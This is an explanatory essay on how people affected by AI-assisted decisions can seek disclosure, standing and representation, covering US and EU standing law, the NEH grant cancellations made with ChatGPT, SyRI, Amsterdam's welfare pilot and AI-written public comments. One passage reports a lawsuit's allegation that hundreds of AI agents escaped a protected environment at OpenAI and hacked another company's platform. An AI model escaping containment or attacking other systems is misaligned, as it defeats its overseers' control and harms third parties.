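A lawsuit can reveal information that was missing from registers and notices. In the US, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In the early 2010s Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued and obtained the formula, and the group's experts found serious flaws in the data behind it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had denied these adults due process.

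The Idaho plaintiffs at least knew that their budgets had shrunk. Farmers who have not yet lost any water may have no claim, and without one they cannot get documents through discovery. In suits against federal agencies, judges generally rely on the file of documents behind the agency's decision, and that file may be missing, as it was in the humanities grants case.

European courts generally order less disclosure than American ones. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that lets people with a plausible claim that defective software harmed them ask a court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, such as a commercial farmer's crops. The AI planner would also have to be defective, and it may not be if it did what the company wanted.

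### Plans that name nobody

Almost all these rights belong to the person the decision is about. Colorado's law covers only technology that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual, and a river's flow is not personal data. If an AI system ranked the 120 maintenance workers for dismissal, each of them could use that law. If a plan said only that the company should cut 120 jobs, they probably couldn't use the law until a person or system started choosing whom to dismiss.

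The AI Act does not ensure that the farmer learns a plan was made with AI, however the planner is classified. Systems for water and electricity supply are on the high-risk list only if they are safety components. Under the Omnibus, a system meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, but a planner that dries out fields while working as intended has not failed. If the planner is not a safety component, there is no register entry and the farmer has no right to an explanation. If it is, the provider registers it nationally rather than in the EU database, and the right to an explanation under Article 86 does not apply.

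The amended Act still applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the neighbouring country is outside the EU, its farmers are not in that group.

North Carolina's phrase, "those who may be impacted", would cover the farmers if a state agency ran the dams, but nobody can enforce the duty in which it appears. Lawmakers have tended to give enforceable rights to people whom an operator can easily identify, and only vague promises to everyone else. An operator can post a public notice without knowing who will read it, so practicality does not justify this difference. Colorado already accepts such a notice for loans and jobs.

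Labelling a plan as made with AI would not help much on its own, because so many executives now use AI that almost every plan could soon have the label. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. They add that explanations of AI are often too technical, cover only the model's inner workings and give people no way to change anything.

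One of the North Carolina council members similarly said that a rule making data centres disclose how much text their AI systems process, but not where their electricity comes from, would produce a "fairly meaningless" number. Likewise, the dam company could publish the planner's technical manual without helping the farmers. They need to know how much water the company will release in each week of spring, what goals it gave the planner, and where to send an objection before the directors vote.

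## Who qualifies to bring a challenge in court

Farmers can challenge the dam plan in court only if they have standing, and the rules for standing vary widely by country. US federal courts turn away people whose only complaint is that a plan breaks the law, while Indian courts may open a case in response to a letter from someone with no personal stake in it.

A court that finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the plan is lawful.

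### Injury, cause and remedy in American federal courts

The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between parties. The Supreme Court set out the modern test for who can sue in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* in 1992. A plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either present or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to relieve it.

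In *Lujan*, an environmental group challenged a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without checking the effect on endangered species. One member had been to Egypt, where the United States was helping to repair the Aswan High Dam, and hoped to return and see a Nile crocodile. Another hoped to go back to Sri Lanka, where an American-funded project threatened elephants and leopards. Neither had made definite plans, and the court held that an intention to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury.

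The injury requirement excludes people who object on principle and people whose loss is too uncertain. The traceability requirement excludes many people whose loss depends on someone else's free choice, though courts accept the link when that person's reaction was easy to predict. The requirement of a likely remedy is easy to overlook when a plan involves AI. The farmers would do better to challenge the schedule than the use of the planner, because if a judge forbade the planner, the directors could adopt the same schedule without it and the fields would still go dry.

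A legal duty to study a plan makes it easier to sue. The court noted in *Lujan* that someone living beside the site of a federally licensed dam can sue over a missing environmental study, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. The person living beside the site does not have to prove that the study would have changed the decision.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the court tightened the requirement of concrete harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people could sue over the false label. The other 6,332 could not, even though Congress had given them a right to damages, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. By the same reasoning, if a law required the dam company to disclose its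 planner and it failed to do so, a farmer might still have to show some harm from not having been told in order to sue in federal court.

An association may sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. A long-standing interest in a subject, such as rivers, does not count as an injury.

### Wider and narrower rules elsewhere

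The EU's own courts are stricter in one respect. People challenging an EU institution's decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in 1963, when a German clementine importer called Plaumann challenged a decision on import duties. The court rejected the case because the decision affected Plaumann only as an importer, which anyone could become.

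Under this test, a harm that many people share is harder to challenge than one that falls on a few. In 2021 the court applied it to families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. It held that they had no individual concern, even if climate change affected each of them differently. A treaty change in 2009 removed the need to show individual concern when challenging some general rules. People can also often start in a national court instead, which may refer the question to the EU court.

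The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that most European countries and the EU have joined, gives environmental groups much wider access to the courts. A group that meets the conditions in national law counts as having a sufficient interest to challenge decisions on certain large projects, without proving harm to itself or a member. Germany once let such groups rely only on rules that protected individuals, which excluded much of nature conservation law. The EU Court of Justice rejected that restriction in 2011, in a case about a coal power station.

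The treaty's list of projects includes dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of new or additional water. That wording might cover a plan to store more of the spring melt, although the drafters probably had construction in mind. The treaty also forbids discrimination by nationality or residence, which helps people across a border. The treaty does not help the 120 workers, since losing a job is not an environmental matter.

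India has one of the most open systems. In *S.P. Gupta* (1981), its Supreme Court held that any member of the public acting in good faith could sue on behalf of people too poor or disadvantaged to come to court themselves. Judges have treated letters as petitions, including one about bonded labourers in stone quarries. These cases mostly concern the duties of public authorities.

The table applies if a public authority had to approve the dam plan and, for the EU test, if that authority was an EU institution.

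| Test | Farmer below the dams | Seed merchant | Environmental association in the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Yes, if a loss of water is likely | Perhaps, if lost sales are easy to predict | Only through a member whom the plan harms |
| EU individual concern | Almost certainly not, since anyone may farm | No | Almost certainly not |
| Aarhus Convention | Yes | Depends on national law | Yes, if it meets the national conditions |
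| Indian public interest litigation | Yes | Yes, though a commercial motive would count against it | Yes |

Open standing has attracted people seeking publicity or an advantage over a business rival. In 2010 the Indian Supreme Court told judges to check petitioners' credentials and to impose costs for frivolous cases. Petitioners who have standing can still lose. A group opposed to the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river filed a petition in 1994, and in 2000 the court allowed construction to continue, partly because the group had filed too late.

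### The humanities grants case

American courts have applied their rules to an AI-driven plan in a dispute over humanities grants. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on the cancellations on 7 May 2026, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

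NEH staff began by rating grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then took over. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

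Fox used ChatGPT to check the grants that NEH staff had considered unrelated to the banned subjects. Each prompt contained a short description of the project and the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and the answer had to be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. A project on Chinese American veterans went on the list for termination, while one on veterans in West Texas did not. Fox and Cavanaugh read none of the applications. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

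Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, asked them to spare some of the grants but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". They refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons, and later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job.

The termination letters carried McDonald's name and did not mention ChatGPT. When several recipients asked how to appeal, the NEH replied that it offered no means of resolving disputes, so their only remaining option was to go to court.

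#### Who could sue

McMahon ruled in July 2025 that individual scholars who had lost grants had standing because they had lost money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, for example, lost a $60,000 grant after arranging a year's leave from Pennsylvania State University to write a book about a temple theft.

The Authors Guild, the Modern Language Association, the American Historical Association and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) could sue on behalf of their members. The Authors Guild could do so even though it did not claim ever to have received an NEH grant itself, because the case fitted its purpose and its members did not have to take part individually.

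The associations had also complained that the administration was dismantling the NEH by closing programmes and dismissing staff, which would damage future funding. McMahon dismissed those claims, partly for lack of standing and partly because they were unsuitable for a court to decide. A historian who had hoped to apply the following year, for example, had not lost a grant. The court could therefore review the cancellation of a $60,000 grant, but not the closure of the office that would have awarded future grants.

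An association's challenge can also fail because someone else suffered the loss. When the government cut Columbia University's funding, a professors' union sued but the university did not. A judge in the same Manhattan court held that the union lacked standing, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2026). On 14 May 2026 the appeals court declared the case moot, because Columbia and the government had made a deal that restored most of the money.

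#### The missing documents

The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, as its complete record of the decision. None showed how the grants were chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record and let the plaintiffs search further. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, which showed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and not searched in good faith.

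The government missed a deadline even after the December ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that McMahon wrote on the plaintiffs' request, "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes".

The plaintiffs had standing because the government had cancelled their grants, regardless of how it chose which grants to cancel. They won a preliminary injunction in July 2025, before the court had any detailed evidence about ChatGPT. A rule requiring people to prove AI's role before suing would probably have ended the case before that evidence came out.

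#### Outcome and appeal

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE staff had no legal authority to make them. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discriminatory labels. McMahon replied that the government could not treat AI output as "the act of some independent, intervening actor", because officials had adopted the labels as their own. This reasoning concerned equal protection, but it would also help a plaintiff show that an injury is traceable to the operator and not just to its software.

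The order covers a class of about 1,400 grant recipients. It permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations and requires it to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected. It does not order payment, because claims for money under a contract with the government generally belong in a different court. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

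The dispute has continued in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The scholarly associations want the court to revive their claims about closed offices and programmes. ACLS (2026) gave 29 May as the date for oral argument. The court is also considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon's ruling does not bind other judges, and it applies constitutional limits that a private company like the dam operator would not face.

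### Groups that sue for the public

Unlike the grant recipients, who knew that they had lost something, people whom a government system secretly marks as suspicious may never find out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue over their fear that the government was intercepting their calls abroad, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

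A Dutch court heard a similar complaint in the SyRI case. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret and did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

Several civil rights and privacy groups sued the Dutch government over SyRI, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue to protect interests that many people share and that fall within its stated purpose, so the groups did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal.

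SyRI particularly suits a challenge by groups acting without anyone the system had harmed, because its main fault was secrecy, which also made it hard for individuals to sue. Groups challenging a published plan would have a weaker argument for acting without such a person.

A lawsuit in California will test how far a group can rely on its own expenses to establish its right to sue. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as one in July, when hundreds of AI agents allegedly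 escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The groups call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on these allegations when that article appeared on 13 November.

The suit is about building AI, not an operator's plan, but the same rules on standing could apply to plans. California's courts do not have to follow the federal test. Until 2004 anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then changed the law so that private plaintiffs must themselves have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Unlike in federal court, an association cannot rely on its members' losses to meet this requirement.

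In 2023, California's supreme court accepted that a doctors' association could meet the standing requirement by diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy, provided the work was not simply preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view in 2024, in a case about the abortion pill mifepristone. It held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against what the defendant does.

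Public Citizen and the other groups could therefore plausibly get standing in a California court, though probably not in a federal one. They could more easily rely on the resources they spent responding to past incidents than on a catastrophe that has not happened. If this works, an environmental group that had spent staff time opposing a dam plan in California might be able to do the same. Critics could fairly say that a few hundred hours of staff time is a small injury on which to base a request to freeze an industry. The groups would still have to prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair, which may well be harder than getting standing.

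### Harm that is spread out or only probable

A plan can do serious damage without giving anyone a good case under the American tests. Suppose the dam company's new schedule raises the chance of a dry May from 10% to 15%, and a dry May costs each of 2,000 farms €10,000. The plan then costs each farm an average of €500 a year (5% of €10,000), or €1 million a year across the valley.

Before the spring, the farmers cannot say that they will lose anything, because there is an 85% chance that May will not be dry. After a dry May, they cannot show that the plan probably caused it, because 10 out of every 15 dry Mays would have happened without the plan. Standing requires less proof than winning the case, but a judge looking for an imminent and traceable injury could doubt that the farmers have standing at either time.

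American courts have disagreed about whether an association may solve this problem by adding up its members' risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge the continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer, because an expert expected two to four of the group's nearly half a million members to get skin cancer as a result. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court considered a challenge to rules that removed public comment on small timber sales. The Sierra Club, one of the groups suing, had more than 700,000 members, so some were very likely to visit an affected forest. The court held by five votes to four that this was not enough, and that the groups had to identify a member who would suffer harm.

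The requirement to name those who will be harmed is hard to defend when the total harm is almost certain and only the names are unknown. It is more reasonable when the estimate of harm is unreliable, because an association with enough members could use almost any tiny risk to predict that one of them will be injured. Running the planner with both schedules would improve the estimate, but the farmers may have to sue to get access to the planner.

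An injunction can also be hard to get when a planner revises its advice every week. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction against police chokeholds to a man whom officers had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. McMahon distinguished that case because the termination letters were still in force. A farmer whose field dried out under last May's schedule might have trouble getting an injunction against next May's, which the planner has not produced yet. The farmer could still seek money for the lost crop.

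### The case for strict tests

The main defence of strict standing is the separation of powers. Antonin Scalia, who later wrote the *Lujan* opinion, argued in a 1983 essay that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities and should leave harms that everyone shares to elected politicians. In *Lujan* the court added that if Congress could let anyone sue whenever an agency broke the law, judges would take over the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

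The court applied similar reasoning to private companies in *TransUnion*. Unlike private plaintiffs, public officials answer to voters for which violations they choose to pursue. This concern is fair in the case of the dam plan, since an association in the capital would not have to consider how its lawsuit affected heating bills. The Columbia case suggests that strict rules have another advantage, because they leave the person with the most at stake free to settle.

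Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, replied in 1992 that the injury test has little basis in the Constitution's text or history. English and early American law sometimes let people who had not been injured themselves sue to enforce public duties. Sunstein also argued that whether something counts as an injury depends on what the law protects. Losing the chance to apply for a grant can be a real setback, and calling it too speculative is more a legal judgment than a factual one.

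The humanities case also shows that strict standing rules do not always protect elected politicians. The court dismissed claims that the administration was dismantling an agency that Congress had created and funded. This avoided having judges supervise an agency's staffing, which they are badly placed to do, but it also left no one in that case to defend Congress's decision. Congress can still hold hearings or pass another budget, though a new budget may not help much if the administration won't carry out the last one.

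The separation-of-powers argument for limiting who may sue is strongest when an objector wants a judge to redesign the plan. If the legislature has already required a study or a public hearing, a judge who enforces that requirement leaves the choice of plan with whoever already had it. There is then much less reason to require that the person asking for the study has already suffered a loss, such as a failed harvest.

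## Who speaks for a scattered group

When a plan takes a little from each of 2,000 farms, no single farmer has much reason to fight it, so someone has to object on behalf of them all. Workers may have a union or a works council, but people who share only a river usually have to find or create a representative.

| Representative | Who chooses it | What it may do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
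| Campaign group | Its own founders, members and donors | Publicise a plan, complain and, if it has standing, sue | It puts its own cause first |
| Qualified entity in the EU | A national government, using set criteria | Ask a court to stop a practice or compensate consumers | Many of the people harmed are not consumers |
| Community advisory board | Usually officials | Ask questions and give advice | Officials disregard it, or it has no money |
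| Citizens' panel | A random draw | Hear evidence and make recommendations | It includes few of the people with most at stake |

### Campaign groups and qualified entities

A campaign group can start work without anyone's permission, which helps when the people affected don't know one another. It may also have more power than an official adviser. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the Dutch government introduced the SyRI fraud system despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. Campaign groups later won a court ruling that, unlike this advice, the government could not disregard.

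The drawback is that people cannot dismiss a group that speaks for them. An environmental association might want the dam company to release more water in May for the fish, and the farmers would welcome the help. But in July, when the farmers want to pump water out of the river, the association might oppose them.

EU data protection law deals with this partly through Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people authorise a non-profit group to complain to an authority or seek compensation for them. The law professors Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, welcome this but note that the group can act only in proceedings before courts and authorities and has no say in how the company uses the data.

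The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let "qualified entities", typically consumer associations, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. National governments designate these entities. One that wants to sue in another member state must be non-profit, independent of business interests and able to show a year of public work protecting consumers. A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that anyone has lost money and without each consumer's consent. It can also seek refunds or compensation. Each country decides whether its consumers must opt in to such a claim or are included unless they opt out.

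The AI Act is one of the laws a qualified entity can enforce this way. But the directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so it would help a household with an unlawful electricity bill but not a farmer irrigating a crop for sale. It would not help the 120 maintenance workers either, because they are not the company's consumers.

### Advisory boards and citizens' panels

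American cities have had community boards to advise the police since the 1960s, and many more set them up in the 2010s after protests over police violence against Black people. Cities have no agreed way to decide whom a board represents. San Francisco has a board for each of its ten police districts, while Phoenix has twelve boards for different demographic groups. Either way, officials may wrongly assume that one member's views are typical of a whole district or group.

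Julian Clark and Barry Friedman published a national study of these boards in 2020. As Kaminski and Malgieri report, Clark and Friedman found that the boards usually only give advice and often lack resources, and in many cases the two "came to question the utility" of having one. They suggested other ways for the police to hear from residents, such as community meetings and listening sessions.

Two boards on the west coast deal with surveillance technology. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of protests against a planned surveillance network that included cameras in schools and public housing. At least six of its nine members must live in the city. Seattle's seven-member board assesses how each surveillance tool a city department wants to buy would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five of its members must come from organisations that serve heavily surveilled communities.

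Seattle's group also only advises, but the elected city council has to approve each purchase in advance, so the advice goes to people who can still refuse. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe proposes letting such boards veto algorithms used in criminal justice and choosing their members in much the same way as jurors.

A random draw stops officials and campaigners from picking people who agree with them. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of people hears evidence and discusses it before giving an opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that these polls typically involve 200 to 500 people, and cites Fishkin's finding that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. The result therefore estimates what the public would think if it knew more,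 which may be quite different from what it thinks now.

Who sits on a random panel also depends on the list it is drawn from. If the valley has 50,000 of the country's 5 million people, a national panel of 200 would include about two of them. A panel drawn from the valley alone would include plenty of farmers but leave out most electricity customers and everyone across the border. The panel disbands after it reports, so it cannot check whether the company keeps its promises the following spring.

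### What the law requires operators to do

Kaminski and Malgieri catalogue how American and European rules on data and AI involve affected people. They compare who counts as affected, who may represent them, how operators should consult them, what support they get, what operators must record, and whether the consultation is about one system or general policy.

Some laws refer to civil society organisations, others to affected groups in general or to marginalised communities. Colorado's law on facial recognition by state bodies is unusually exact. It uses a definition from environmental law, under which a neighbourhood qualifies if, for example, more than 40% of its households have low incomes. Almost none of the laws define what it means to represent a group, so the operator often has to decide.

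Methods of consulting affected people vary. EU guidance suggests that a survey may be enough to meet the GDPR's duty to seek people's views, whereas Colorado and Washington State require at least three community meetings before a state agency uses facial recognition. Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that explicitly provides money for affected groups to take part, although they think this kind of support may matter most. A company could pay the groups itself, but they may then be less willing to object.

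Most of these rules are also optional. They typically say that an operator "may" consult people or should do so "where appropriate", and Kaminski and Malgieri know of none that obliges the operator to follow the advice. Some drafts would have made it harder to ignore people quietly. For example, a 2022 bill in the US Congress would have required companies to record which recommendations they rejected and why.

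Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest AI systems. A group would have to show that a system discriminates against or otherwise harms a neighbourhood or community. A successful challenge could make the operator redo its decisions about everyone in the same position, or lead a regulator to review the system or withdraw it from use. If enough people contested a system separately, the operator would also have to reassess its risks and notify the regulator.

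This would work well for an AI system that ranked workers for dismissal, because the employer could correct the fault and run the ranking again. It would work less well for the dam plan, because the directors could stop using the planner and still keep the schedule, so the farmers need a right to contest the plan itself.

A group right also raises the question of whose challenge counts. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that better-resourced groups could take over the process at the expense of more vulnerable ones. If the large farms in the valley settled for little, for example, the small ones might be bound by the result. American courts face the same problem in class actions, where one or a few people sue on behalf of many. The judge must check that they can adequately represent the rest, and must approve any settlement. A group right to contest would need similar safeguards.

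### The review of 80 participatory projects

Even researchers who set out to involve affected people have mostly consulted them on details. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
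|---|---|
| Let participants influence the user interface | 80 |
| Asked for preferences or values, for example in a survey or interview | 68 |
| Returned to the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants influence the AI model, such as its goals or the data it uses | 8 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
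| Let participants rule out using AI | 0 |

Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 cases, often choosing whoever was easy to reach. The interviewees blamed a lack of time and money, as well as targets set by senior managers. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can take the place of a real one.

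The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The review included only papers about designing an AI system, so a team whose participants had persuaded it not to use AI would probably have had nothing to publish. The two eights are stronger evidence, because a team could ask people what the system should be for and still be included. The review mainly covers computing conferences up to 2023, and companies may behave differently.

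Participation also tends to end when the system goes into use. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, points out that AI systems keep changing after launch, when control has usually returned to whoever commissioned them. Its author is helping to build a crisis reporting system in Malawi in which community councils are meant to oversee data and updates. Paying for travel, translation and people's time there costs more than a typical AI development budget.

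### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

In Amsterdam, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, opposed an AI system before the city had tried it on anyone. The council had up to 15 members, some from interest groups, and could advise the city on welfare matters without being asked.

The system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications for investigators to examine more closely. Investigations could delay payments and sometimes led to unannounced home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors. It trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality and gender.

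City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised them to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, but continued the project. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who had approved it.

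For the Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), journalists obtained the Smart Check model and its results. They reported that in the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and it then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

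The city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, Smart Check labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The pilot tested whether the model was better than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate and whether its mistakes affected different groups equally.

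Accounts of the results differ. The journalists found that Smart Check flagged more people than before, was no better than caseworkers at choosing them, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

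The Participation Council could question the plan and get variables removed, but it could not halt the project, which continued for another 20 months. The city's site credits the council with a crucial role in developing Smart Check. That seems fair for the design, but the immediate reason the project stopped was the result of a pilot the council had opposed. The pilot also could not resolve the council's main objection, because even a perfectly unbiased model would have processed everyone's data to find a few cases of fraud.

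The city's approach has some merit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. When the city tested its caseworkers for bias, it found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. A veto in 2022 would have saved money but left the caseworkers' process in place, as the eventual decision to stop did. The Participation Council had always considered that process discriminatory, according to Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, but being able to object to a new system had not helped the council change it.

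### AI models that stand in for people

Designers who lack the time to consult people sometimes use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers played children and actors played patients. Other teams trained a model on people's choices and used it to vote on their behalf. One researcher explained that participants could not vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go.

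That project also showed the method's weakness. A trained model keeps the preferences people had when they trained it, even if they later change their minds. Some participants at first wanted resources close to home, but changed their minds once they started comparing options and thinking about poverty elsewhere. If farmers trained a model after several wet years, it might give up their spring water for too little in return in a dry one.

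The dam company could even have a language model write replies from 2,000 imaginary farmers in an afternoon, without any help from the real ones. This might be worth doing, since it could alert the directors to a problem they had missed. But the replies would only predict the farmers' views, and the real farmers would have no chance to correct them. The company should treat the replies as research and still consult people in the valley.

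AI can also help real people reach a joint position. In the Habermas Machine, people submit opinions, one model drafts group statements, and another predicts which the group will endorse. The participants then criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Tests involved more than 5,700 people, and over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to Zaghouani. Critics worry that a system built to find agreement may hide conflicts.

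Zaghouani proposes a design, not yet tested, that would penalise a draft for leaving out important objections. For a draft s, the penalty is

Erasure(s) = Σ sal(x) × (1 − max sim(c, x))

Here x is an objection that someone has flagged as important, sal(x) is its weight, and sim(c, x) measures how similar in meaning a clause c of the draft is to x. For each objection, the formula uses the most similar clause. Suppose the valley's draft statement covers the large farms' demand for compensation well, with a similarity of 0.9, but barely mentions the small farms' need for water, with a similarity of 0.3. If both objections have a weight of 1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.7, so the system would look for a draft that better addressed the small farms' need for water.

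Similarity is only a rough guide, because a sentence that dismisses an objection can closely resemble it. Zaghouani would therefore let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them and leave the final approval to people. To prevent a flood of challenges, each participant could make only about three per round, with one or two more for those in small groups.

### Objections by the thousand

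People without a representative can also use AI tools to object for themselves. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to check a planning application for possible grounds of objection and write the letter. A couple from Kent created it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that automatically sends a resident's objection to every project under review.

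The first kind of tool could help the farmers a lot. Few would pay a lawyer thousands of euros to protect €500 a year, but many might pay £45 for a competent letter. The second kind could produce objections to plans the sender has never read.

In the best-known case of mass comments, southern California's air quality regulator voted in June 2025 on rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters to encourage electric ones. It expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while an agenda item normally gets fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

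A consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to run the campaign, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* So between 3 and 170 of those 172 emails could have been sent without the supposed sender's knowledge.

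It is not clear that AI wrote these emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign, and the regulator never reached a firm conclusion. It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote, although people inside the agency thought they almost certainly influenced it. The board may well have voted the same way without them. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Board members said they were worried about costs and the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

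There is better evidence that AI is increasing the workload. A correspondence specialist at Britain's Labour Party estimates that half the emails it receives involve AI in some way and says this has made them harder to handle, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of Guardian reporting (2026). Researchers call the problem "agentic flooding". *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes this to ordinary people using AI, though it is hard to tell how much of the rise has other causes.

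AI has made objections much quicker to write but not necessarily quicker to answer. One official reading 20,000 emails at five minutes each would need about 42 working weeks. An agency could use AI to group similar emails, but somebody would still have to check that the grouping had not hidden an unusual objection from a single farm.

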